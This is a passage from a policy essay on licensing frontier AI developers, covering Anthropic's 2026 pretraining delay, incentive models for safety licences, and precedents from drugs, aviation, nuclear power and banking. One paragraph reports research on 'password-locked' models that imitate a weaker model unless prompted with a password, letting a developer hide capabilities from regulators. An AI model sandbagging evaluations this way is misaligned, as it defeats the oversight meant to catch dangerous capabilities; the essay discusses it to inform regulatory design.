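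Anthropic also let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examine internal data and interview staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which was calling for a slower pace, and outsiders could not have made the same estimate from public information.

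On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, moving the start from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related projects.

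He called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Investors seemed untroubled. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for only eleven days, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but this rise does not support the idea that shareholders will always punish a delay.

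Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one group of models and be using its chips for later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if they can see the original schedule.

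Anthropic's other new promise is that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving the capabilities of later ones. It describes this as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticises the promise. He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the details, he thought 85 would have been a more accurate figure than 50.

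Forecasters have tried to quantify the effects of both measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to estimate how long such a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

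| Anthropic's measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |

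A six-week delay can shrink to two or three days because the company's other research continues. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic will have better methods than it had in November, and these will make up for much of the lost time. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it would apply to every new frontier model, but researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

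Lifland thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate, and the project's other figures are medians of very wide ranges. His group wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, so it was likely to find these steps too small. The estimates also cover only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that protection will last well beyond January.

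### What would they have done anyway?

A promise matters only if it changes what a company does, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without it. A company that keeps its word may have promised only what it already planned to do. Even a broken promise may have done some good. OpenAI's superalignment team, for example, received some compute and published research before it closed.

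Companies with safety frameworks tend to score better than those without, but cautious companies are also more likely to write frameworks, so comparing companies doesn't show whether the frameworks caused the better scores.

The best evidence that promises change behaviour comes from Anthropic. The company says it developed more accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply with its own policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic has an interest in making these claims, but the filters exist and the dates are consistent with its account. California, New York and the European Union have also drawn on these policies in writing legal requirements, which apply even to companies that never made voluntary promises.

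A company's promises are a poor guide to when it will pause training. Anthropic announced its longest known training delay nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, and OpenAI halted part of its training after an accident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests. A company that rewrites a pledge may therefore still care about safety, but a government can't count on the pledge when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic has said in writing that competition is one reason why.

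January will be a small test of whether Anthropic keeps its promise. The company has said it will wait longer if its alignment and security are not good enough. If it starts on schedule, that could mean either that the work succeeded or that the company lowered its standard. Evaluators could tell which if Anthropic gave them the standard before the deadline and let them publish whether it had changed.

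## How could a licence make safety profitable?

A company loses little by dropping a voluntary safety promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A licence makes carelessness cost more in two ways. A company with poor safety evidence waits longer to earn money from a new model, and one that becomes careless after approval can lose the right to sell its models.

### From a standard to a sale

The regulator first sets a standard, which might be, for example, that a model give a beginner no real help in making a biological weapon. The company collects evidence that its model meets the standard, a reviewer checks the evidence, and the regulator decides. The company may sell the model only after approval. The regulator can suspend or withdraw that approval if the model later proves dangerous or the company breaks the conditions.

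In the scheme *Certified Safe* sets out, a board of independent experts and officials would follow each project from before training. The agency would have full access to the finished model, rerun a sample of the company's experiments and run some of its own. If the board could not verify that a requirement was met, the company could supply more evidence, change the model or apply for a narrower release. After approval, the company would report accidents, and both the company and the agency would retest the model as people found new ways to use it. If the company broke the conditions of its approval, the agency could fine it, or suspend or revoke the approval.

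The regulator can also approve a model with conditions. Anderljung and colleagues would let a company release a model without extra restrictions if severe harm looked extremely unlikely. If the evidence was inconclusive, the company would have to monitor the model closely for perhaps 12 months. A model with some dangerous uses and some safe ones could go on sale with identity checks on customers or a ban on certain applications. If the company could not contain a model's severe risks, it would have to hold the model back and should consider deleting it. A company with good evidence that its model is safe can therefore sell to a larger market as well as launch earlier.

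A company that needs a licence to launch loses money when approval is delayed. North, the invented company from the earlier example, earns 40 a year when it and its rival South are both careful, and gains 19 by being careless. Suppose that all of North's profit depends on a new model, and the regulator sends its application back for six months because the safety evidence is thin. North would lose 20, more than it gained by being careless. People who produce good safety evidence therefore help North launch sooner.

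The wait for approval also reduces the gain. Part of the 19 came from releasing ahead of South, and North can't do that while its application is with the regulator. But the wait gives North more reason to be careful only if careful companies are approved sooner. If every application takes six months, careful and careless companies lose the same amount.

### When does carelessness cost too much?

After approval, North has future profit to protect. Three quantities decide whether it is worth protecting:

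- *G* is what the company gains by being careless.
- *V* is the licence value, the future profit it would lose with the licence.
- *q* is the chance that carelessness costs it the licence.

Care pays when

*q* × *V* ≥ *G*

North's *G* is 19. To find *V*, suppose North expects to earn 40 a year indefinitely and discounts future money at 10% a year. The licence is then worth 400, because 400 invested at 10% would also bring in 40 a year. Dividing 19 by 400 gives 4.75%, so North does better to be careful if the chance that the regulator would catch it being careless and withdraw the licence is above 4.75%, or slightly less than one in twenty.

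That is an encouraging result, but it depends on the size of the penalty and on whether North believes in it.

| What North faces | What it could lose | What it takes to make care pay |
|---|---|---|
| Certain withdrawal if caught | 400 | A 4.75% chance of being caught |
| A three-month ban on sales if caught | 10 | Nothing is enough, because even certain detection costs North less than 19 |
| Withdrawal that North expects only one time in ten when caught | 400, one time in ten | A 47.5% chance of being caught |
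| Certain withdrawal, after unlicensed rivals have halved North's future profit | 200 | A 9.5% chance of being caught |
| The same rivals, and withdrawal only one time in ten | 200, one time in ten | A 95% chance of being caught |

North's regulator might cope with either weakness alone, but in the last case it has both, so it would have to catch almost every careless act.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to data protection in India. Its illustrative figures are 100 million rupees a year for complying with the law, 2.5 billion for the maximum penalty and 1 billion for reputational damage. On these figures, a company does better to comply once the combined chance of a breach and a penalty exceeds 2.9%. The penalty is already large, so if the law fails, the more likely reason is that the regulator lacks the staff to find breaches. A licence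 worth 400 puts an AI regulator in a similar position, where better inspection would usually help more than a heavier penalty.

The simple condition assumes that a careful company never loses its licence. Suppose North has a 3% chance of losing it however careful it is, because of a faulty test or a quarrel with the government. Carelessness must then raise the chance to 7.75% for care to be profitable, because North's incentive depends on how much its own conduct changes the risk. If a regulator punishes companies at random, they may fear losing their licences but have no more reason to be careful.

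The industry changes so fast that a licence may also not stay valuable for long. If North's managers think that the race will be over in two years and the licence will be worth nothing afterwards, *V* falls from 400 to about 69 and *q* has to reach about 27%. The gain from cheating, *G*, may be rising at the same time. *Certified Safe* predicts that companies will be most tempted to break the rules when extremely valuable AI seems close. If *G* rose to 200 while *V* stayed at 400, the regulator would have to catch half of all carelessness. The incentive could therefore be weakest when the models are most dangerous, which is a reason to have inspectors in place well before then.

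### Tests that find real danger

A test gives companies little reason to be careful if careless developers pass it as easily as careful ones. A company may also work on passing the test instead of reducing the danger. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. AI developers could cheat in a similar way. *Certified Safe* describes research showing that a model can be "password-locked", so that it imitates a weaker model unless the user's request contains a password. A company could keep the password from the regulator, who would then see only the weaker behaviour.

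Secret tests, repeated experiments, access to the model's internal workings and employees who are willing to talk all make such tricks harder. A Volkswagen employee told the regulators about the software. *Certified Safe* expresses uncertainty about how serious faked results would be in AI. Experiments on models are harder to observe than test flights, but the regulator could repeat many of them.

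Even honestly run tests can let the wrong companies into the market. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) treats a licence as a bet. A company pays a fee to enter the market, and how its model performs in a sample of tests determines what it may charge. The regulator wants every company that meets the standard to expect a profit and enter, and every other company to expect a loss and stay out. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can achieve both only if no mixture of unacceptable models counts as acceptable and a technical condition about borderline cases holds.

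Ordinary checklists often fail this requirement. Suppose that a model must refuse more than 70% of dangerous requests about biology and more than 70% of those about hacking. A company has two models, and each fails one of the tests:

| | Refuses dangerous biology requests | Refuses dangerous hacking requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 50% | Fails |
| Model B | 50% | 100% | Fails |
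| Each request goes to A or B at random | 75% | 75% | Passes |

The company passes without improving either model. A regulator that sees only the answers can't tell this mixture from a single model that refuses 75% of both kinds of request, so if it rejects the mixture, it must also reject the single model, which meets the standard. Singh and colleagues assume that the regulator can't look inside. An agency with the full access that *Certified Safe* proposes would see that there were two models, which more testing of answers wouldn't reveal.

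The level of the standard matters too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it for one use. Without a rule, the specialist adds some safety to whatever the developer has done. If a weak rule makes the specialist reach a minimum, the developer can do less and leave the specialist to make up the difference. The specialist then does just enough to comply, and the product can end up less safe than with no rule. This is a reason to set a high standard and apply it directly to the developer.

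### Would a government take the licence away?

Revoking a frontier developer's whole licence would cut off its customers, perhaps including hospitals and government departments, and could ruin its shareholders. The company's managers know this and may reasonably doubt that any government would revoke it.

A smaller penalty can work just as well if companies believe the regulator will impose it. If North is sure that the regulator would stop its sales for a year after catching it, it risks losing 40, and care becomes profitable once the chance of being caught reaches 47.5%. The threshold is the same for full withdrawal if North expects the regulator to carry it out only one time in ten. A one-year ban also does much less damage if the regulator has made a mistake. The regulator could start with narrower steps, such as suspending one model or refusing permission for the next training run, and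 keep full withdrawal for companies that continue to break the rules.

The speed of the AI industry gives developers a reason not to cheat the regulator. *Certified Safe* points out that a new model overtakes the best existing one every year, so a developer always needs another approval soon. If the regulator has caught it cheating, the next review may be slower, stricter and more expensive, and rivals can overtake the developer while it waits. Aircraft makers need approval for new designs much less often, which *Certified Safe* suggests may explain why Boeing was willing to mislead the American regulator about the 737 MAX.

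Events in June 2026 suggest that the American government is willing to confront a leading developer. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, the government issued a directive three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model. It did so partly because of a disagreement over a supposed flaw that could let an adversary bypass the model's safeguards. Sen's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the government also influenced the release terms of two powerful models within weeks of setting up a supposedly voluntary review.

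A government that acts quickly makes its threat to withdraw a licence more believable, but a company learns to be careful only if the government acts because of carelessness. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, warns that officials who can stop a company earning money from a model can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on the model's output. Such demands would make North more likely to lose its licence even when it was careful, which would be unfair and would also weaken the incentive.

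The remedy is to limit the grounds for refusal. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes letting the government block or reverse a release only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval system's formal procedures would give American developers enough legal protection even if the constitutional right to free speech covers language models. Such procedures would also strengthen the incentive for safety, because a company that receives written reasons for a refusal knows what to fix.

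### Rivals without a licence

A licence is worth less when other companies can sell a similar product without one. In the original payoff table, a careful North earns only 19 a year if South is careless. If South needs no licence and stays careless, North's licence is worth 190 instead of 400, and *q* has to reach 10%. An unlicensed South can also cause all the harm that the licence was meant to prevent.

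Some companies could escape licensing because a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the cost of a model with the abilities implied by the usual threshold of 10^26 operations would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. Better methods let developers reach those abilities with less computation and stay below the threshold, while cheaper chips bring many small companies above it. Raising the threshold would therefore miss dangerous models, and lowering it would overwhelm the regulator. *Certified Safe* describes this as one of the hardest problems for its plan. It suggests several thresholds with increasing duties, and an agency with the power to move them.

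Open-weight models are harder to regulate this way. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download a model, run it privately and change it. Smith gives Meta's Llama models as an example. A regulator can withdraw the developer's licence after publication, but it can't recall the copies. The threat of losing the licence may also be weak if the developer gives the model away and earns little from it. A licence that covers the developer's whole business would restore some of that threat, but the regulator would still have to rely mainly on its decision before publication.

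For that reason, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* treats publishing a model's weights and selling access to it as separate steps that each need approval. The tests should also differ, because a company that sells access can monitor its customers and repair a safeguard, while anyone with the weights can train the safeguard away. A regulator would need to test an open-weight model in the most dangerous form a competent user could give it. Many smaller models would probably pass, and the regulator would have little reason to stop their publication.

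Foreign companies need a licence to sell in a country that requires one. A company with many customers there has a lot to lose if the regulator refuses it a licence, but a developer with no business there loses nothing. If that developer publishes its weights, the country can punish local firms for using them but has almost no influence over the developer.

The incentive can work even if the licence doesn't apply worldwide. North needs to keep enough of its future profit for the licence to be worth protecting, and a foreign model that is a year behind may take few of its customers. Preventing the harm requires wider coverage, because a model that is a year behind could still help someone make a weapon. A national licence can therefore make domestic companies careful but leave part of the danger in place.

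### Permission to train or permission to sell?

Permission to train and permission to release give a regulator different powers, and they give the company different incentives.

| | Development licence | Deployment licence |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator can examine | The company's security, records, plans and forecasts | The finished model |
| Which harms it can prevent | Theft, accidents in training and dangerous use inside the company | Misuse by customers and accidents after release |
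| What a refusal costs the company | Delay, and chips standing idle | The cost of training, and all revenue from the model |
| Main weakness | The model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it | It comes too late for anything that happens before release |

A deployment licence gives the company a stronger reason to produce good evidence than a training licence does, because the company has already paid for training and wants the revenue. It also puts more pressure on the regulator, since refusing means telling a company that it can't deploy a model that cost billions of dollars. A refusal before training wastes much less money and may be easier to make.

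A deployment licence would not have applied to the Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing. Threatening to delay a model's release also has no effect on a developer that keeps the model for its own research, even though that model could still escape or help build a more dangerous one.

Smith describes a compromise in which a company needs a licence only to release a model, but the licence has conditions about how the company trained it. A company that protected the weights badly could then not sell the model. This makes security profitable with a single approval, but the approval comes too late if a thief has already copied the weights. The licence also wouldn't affect a model that the company never means to sell.

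*Certified Safe* proposes both licences, but accepts that the law might at first cover only release, and add permission to train once theft became more likely. Since the events of summer 2026, there is a good case for requiring both from the start. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed a three-tier licensing system in Britain for developing and deploying models above certain amounts of computation. Its proposal would also ban some abilities outright, such as a model's ability to copy itself without permission.

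Permission to train is fairly easy to enforce, because a very large training run needs a data centre that few companies have. Use inside the company is much harder to control. On the day training ends, a developer could secretly copy the model and give it to its engineers while the regulator was still examining the original. *Certified Safe* counts this among its most serious unsolved problems. Records of what runs on the company's chips would help, as would protecting and rewarding employees who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021.

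An internal-use condition also has to leave room for safety work, since researchers can't study a model they aren't allowed to run. The regulator could let a small team test the new model in isolation, then allow wider use as evidence accumulated. Companies would have the same incentive as before release, because wider internal use is valuable to them and they would get it sooner with better evidence.

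### What the wait would cost

Each month of review delays useful models as well as dangerous ones. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues that a broad American approval system would put the country's lead in AI at risk. It favours having the government work with companies on technical tests and share what they learn. *Certified Safe* agrees that the effect on America's lead is a serious problem in an industry where, by its account, no company is ever more than a year ahead.

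The example of North and South shows when the wait is worth it. If both companies are careless, together they earn 76 a year and cause 120 of harm to outsiders, so society is 44 worse off. If both are careful, they earn 80 and cause none of that harm. A licence that makes both careful is therefore worth 124 a year. Suppose the review also costs each company three months' profit, or 20 in total. The licence is still worthwhile unless customers lose more than 104 by waiting. But if the harm to outsiders were only a tenth as large, the licence would be worth 16, which is less than the companies lose by waiting, even before counting customers' losses.

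So the case for licensing depends heavily on how dangerous the models are, and also on how the rules are designed. Anderljung and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could burden safety research itself, and suggest subsidies to help smaller companies comply.

Regulators can shorten the wait without lowering the standard. If they agree on the tests with the company during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, the company can begin testing as soon as the model is ready. Reviewers also get faster with practice. The median time for approving a new medicine in the United States fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Even 11 months would be far too long for an AI model, because rivals would have released something better by then.

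Some of the cost will remain. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), audits and fines make an AI provider invest more in safety, but they reduce the profit from using AI and so may slow its spread. Slower spread is a loss if the product is safe but may be a benefit if it is dangerous, and a regulator has to decide before knowing for certain which it is.

### When nobody can measure safety

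American rules for commercial space launches require that the expected number of casualties from certain hazards not exceed 0.0001. *Certified Safe* doubts that a regulator could set such a precise limit for AI, because models are too new and change too quickly to have produced the necessary data. It identifies two larger difficulties. Nobody knows how to list every way a model could cause harm, or has reliable experiments for every item on such a list. A regulator may also assume that the worst future accident will resemble the worst past one.

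In his June essay, Amodei acknowledges two general versions of this objection. One, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. The other, the Collingridge dilemma, is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to control them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought detailed rules would probably miss the most important risks, and he supported disclosure instead. By June 2026 he believed the risks had become clear enough for compulsory testing by outsiders.

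The ambiguous results of Anthropic's own biological tests show that the objection still has force. A clear risk doesn't guarantee a clear test.

Weak tests reduce the incentive to be careful, however the regulator treats inconclusive results. If it approves every model with an inconclusive result, careless companies get through, but if it refuses them all, careful companies gain nothing from their care. Buhl and colleagues offer a partial answer in the safety case, which doesn't depend on any one test. But reviewers still have to judge the argument, and they may disagree.

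Another option is limited release, where a company with inconclusive evidence could sell to a small group of known customers, watch what happened and apply again. This works for dangers that appear gradually and that the company can reverse, but it works badly for open-weight models and for dangers that could cause a catastrophe the first time they appeared.

Much of the system also doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis of OpenAI's proposals for regulation, notes that governments would still have to do much of the work, including defining thresholds and creating organisations to assess the models. A government that required full approval now would have to rely on tests that aren't yet good enough to decide whether a model should be approved.

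A licence could begin with conditions that inspectors can already check: whether a company protects its weights, records what runs on its chips, monitors its models and reports accidents. A company that could lose its licence for neglecting these duties would have a reason to spend money on them now. The regulator could then add each test of the models' abilities once evidence showed that it separated dangerous models from safe ones.

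## What has licensing done in other dangerous industries?

Governments have licensed drug makers, aircraft manufacturers, nuclear power stations and banks for decades, and the results can be compared with the calculations about North and South. The drug industry shows whether companies will pay for safety evidence when they can't sell without it. Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies on the company's own experts. Nuclear power shows under what conditions companies police one another, and banking shows whether fear of losing a valuable licence restrains risk-taking.

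### Medicines: who pays for the evidence?

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. No law required a safety test. The government could punish the company only for misbranding the product as an "elixir", a name that implied it contained alcohol.

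In 1938 Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug, though the agency had only 60 days to object. Congress passed a stricter law in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. It gave the FDA 180 days instead of 60 and required companies to prove in clinical trials that a drug was both safe and effective.

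Between 1938 and 1962, drug companies had to give the FDA evidence that their products were safe, but not that they worked. The FDA later reviewed the drugs it had approved in those years, with help from the National Academy of Sciences. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about three in ten. Many companies had met the legal requirement without ever establishing whether their products worked.

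Today a company that wants a drug approved pays for most of the trials. The first trials usually involve a few dozen people and look for a safe dose. Later trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Hospital doctors treat the patients, and a specialist contractor often manages the trial. The FDA comments on the design beforehand, inspects some of the hospitals and reanalyses the patient data instead of relying on the company's summary. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median trial used to win approval cost $19 million. Companies also pay for the drugs that fail, and only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

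Companies pay because approval is worth far more, and an American voucher scheme shows how much they will pay to get it sooner. A company that develops a drug for certain neglected diseases can receive a voucher that cuts the FDA's target for reviewing another drug from ten months to six, and it can sell that voucher. AbbVie paid $350 million for one in 2015, and others have commonly sold for around $100 million or more. So a drug company will pay several times the cost of a typical trial for a decision four months earlier. This is good evidence that a company waiting to launch a product will spend heavily on whatever brings the launch closer.

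The incentive weakens once the drug is on sale. For serious illnesses, the FDA sometimes approves a drug on early evidence if the company promises to finish a confirming trial later. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished trials. About a third of those had a trial past its planned completion date, though some of the others were recent approvals. Congress responded by letting the FDA require that the trial be under way before approval. An AI regulator that allowed a limited release in exchange for later tests would face similar delays, and could likewise require that the tests be under way before the release.

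### The price of waiting and of getting it wrong

A slow regulator can also kill people by keeping good medicines from them. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs a year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics replied that the decline had started before the law and that many of the missing drugs might have been useless.

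Later evidence on review speed is more precise. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and work faster without changing its standard for approval. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe had cost at most about 56,000. On these figures, the earlier delays did more harm than the unsafe drugs approved under the faster system.

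The FDA can still make very large mistakes. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the drug's maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new treatments approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that 71 later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public alert. Only three were withdrawn. Trials with a few thousand patients miss rare harms, so the FDA has to keep monitoring treatments after it approves them.

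Deadlines may add to the errors. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. If Carpenter and his colleagues are right, a law that forces an AI regulator to decide quickly also needs to give it enough staff to do so.

### Aviation: when the company's engineers act for the regulator

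A large aircraft has too many parts for government engineers to check them all. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve designs and test results on its behalf, a practice called delegated certification. The company still pays these employees, and since 2009 Boeing has managed its own unit of them under FAA supervision. When the 737 MAX was in trouble, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen staff.

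Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if its pilots needed that training. But the MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down.

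The first version of the MCAS software could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and needed two kinds of measurement to agree before it acted. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A fault in that sensor could now make the software push the plane into a dive repeatedly.

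The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of the MCAS software, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. The FAA officials who agreed in 2016 that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know how much stronger the software had become. An international panel of regulators convened by the FAA also concluded, in 2019, that the agency had known too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's assessment of it was adequate.

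A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then calculated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

The House committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of its delegated employees, in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. Doing the job properly takes some courage, because an engineer who reports a fault to the regulator may delay a colleague's project and annoy the manager who decides on promotions.

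The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than the simulator training would have. By the earlier formula for licence value, Boeing had every reason to be careful. But the formula rests on the assumption that a company decides like one person who weighs all the costs. The Boeing managers responsible for the schedule and the price were thinking about a launch date, and a disaster years later may have seemed very unlikely to them. A large penalty works only if someone inside the company has the information and the authority to act on it.

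The FAA has delegated work for most of the period in which flying became safe, so the record doesn't show that delegation makes flying dangerous. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. A collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people.

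Certification doesn't explain all of the improvement in aviation safety. Engines, radar and pilot training also improved, and the industry learns unusually well from its failures. In the United States, a board independent of the FAA investigates accidents and publishes the causes. Since 1976, pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, so airlines hear about many dangers before anybody dies.

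The failure with the MAX was more specific. The FAA had delegated the checking of a system to Boeing employees, who did not make sure the agency knew when the system later changed. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA more control over who sits in the company's checking unit and protected those employees from interference. The FAA has also used penalties well short of closing Boeing. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency capped MAX production at 38 planes a month until Boeing improved its quality control. The cap lasted until October 2025, so the FAA was willing to restrict a company that the country could hardly do without.

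### Nuclear power: do companies police one another?

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The accident caused no known immediate deaths, but it turned much of the public against nuclear power, which hurt even the companies that had run their reactors well.

They responded within the year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American company that runs a nuclear power station belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from rival operators spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watches the staff at work and gives the plant a grade. INPO shares the lessons of each fault with all its members. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO also presented the inspection results at an annual meeting of chief executives,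 where the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers.

The grades affect operators' finances as well as their pride. The operators own a mutual insurance company, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. An operator that ignored the inspectors could therefore pay more for insurance, and one that left INPO could lose its cover.

The record since then is good. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign that something has gone wrong, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one per reactor a year by the end of the 1990s. But the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

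Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests that INPO needed the backing of a government regulator with the power to close plants. Rees recounts that INPO, which used inspectors from other companies, repeatedly warned the owner about poor management there, with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator found that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut. INPO then told the company's board that its senior managers were to blame, and the top two executives soon left.

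The chemical industry tried something similar without inspections or penalties. After a leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members and may have reduced it more slowly. Companies that polluted heavily could join and benefit from the other members' reputation. The comparison with INPO suggests that a shared reputation gives companies a reason to set up a common standard but is not enough to make them follow it.

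In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects a similar problem in AI. An "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation, but each developer considers only its own share when deciding how careful to be. Careful developers therefore have a selfish reason to want careless ones inspected. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though this argument doesn't depend on insurance.

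Frontier AI developers also compete with each other, whereas American nuclear operators in 1979 mostly did not. Each utility sold electricity in its own territory at a price that officials had approved, so it lost nothing by teaching a neighbour how to run a reactor. Frontier developers would be showing their methods to companies that want their customers.

Later events in the nuclear industry weaken this objection. Around the turn of the century, about half of American reactors passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets. In 2014 Catherine Hausman compared them with the other reactors and found that safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some measures improved. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so avoiding faults was profitable. Peer inspection can survive competition where the same precautions improve both reliability and safety.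 It would be harder to sustain for AI safeguards that protect only third parties, because a developer can neglect those safeguards without losing revenue.

### Banking: does a valuable licence restrain risk?

A bank's licence is called a charter, and economists call the future profit that goes with it charter value or franchise value. This is the licence value, *V*, in the earlier example. Banking is the best place to test the idea because governments insure deposits. Insured customers have little reason to care what the bank does with their money, so its owners can gamble and leave the losses to the insurance fund.

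Suppose a bank with no money of its own can make a loan that is equally likely to earn 10 or lose 10. The owners would gain 5 on average, because the deposit insurance fund would cover the loss. If the loss would also cost them a charter worth 20, they would lose 5 on average, so they would turn the loan down.

For decades after deposit insurance began in the 1930s, American banks rarely failed, but they failed in large numbers in the 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tried to explain the delay. States had long protected banks by limiting where rivals could open branches. As those limits loosened and other financial companies began to compete for savings, charters lost value and banks had less reason to protect them. Keeley's 1988 draft tested the idea on 85 large banking groups from 1970 to 1986. Groups with higher charter value had a larger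 cushion of their owners' money. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that these depositors thought them safer.

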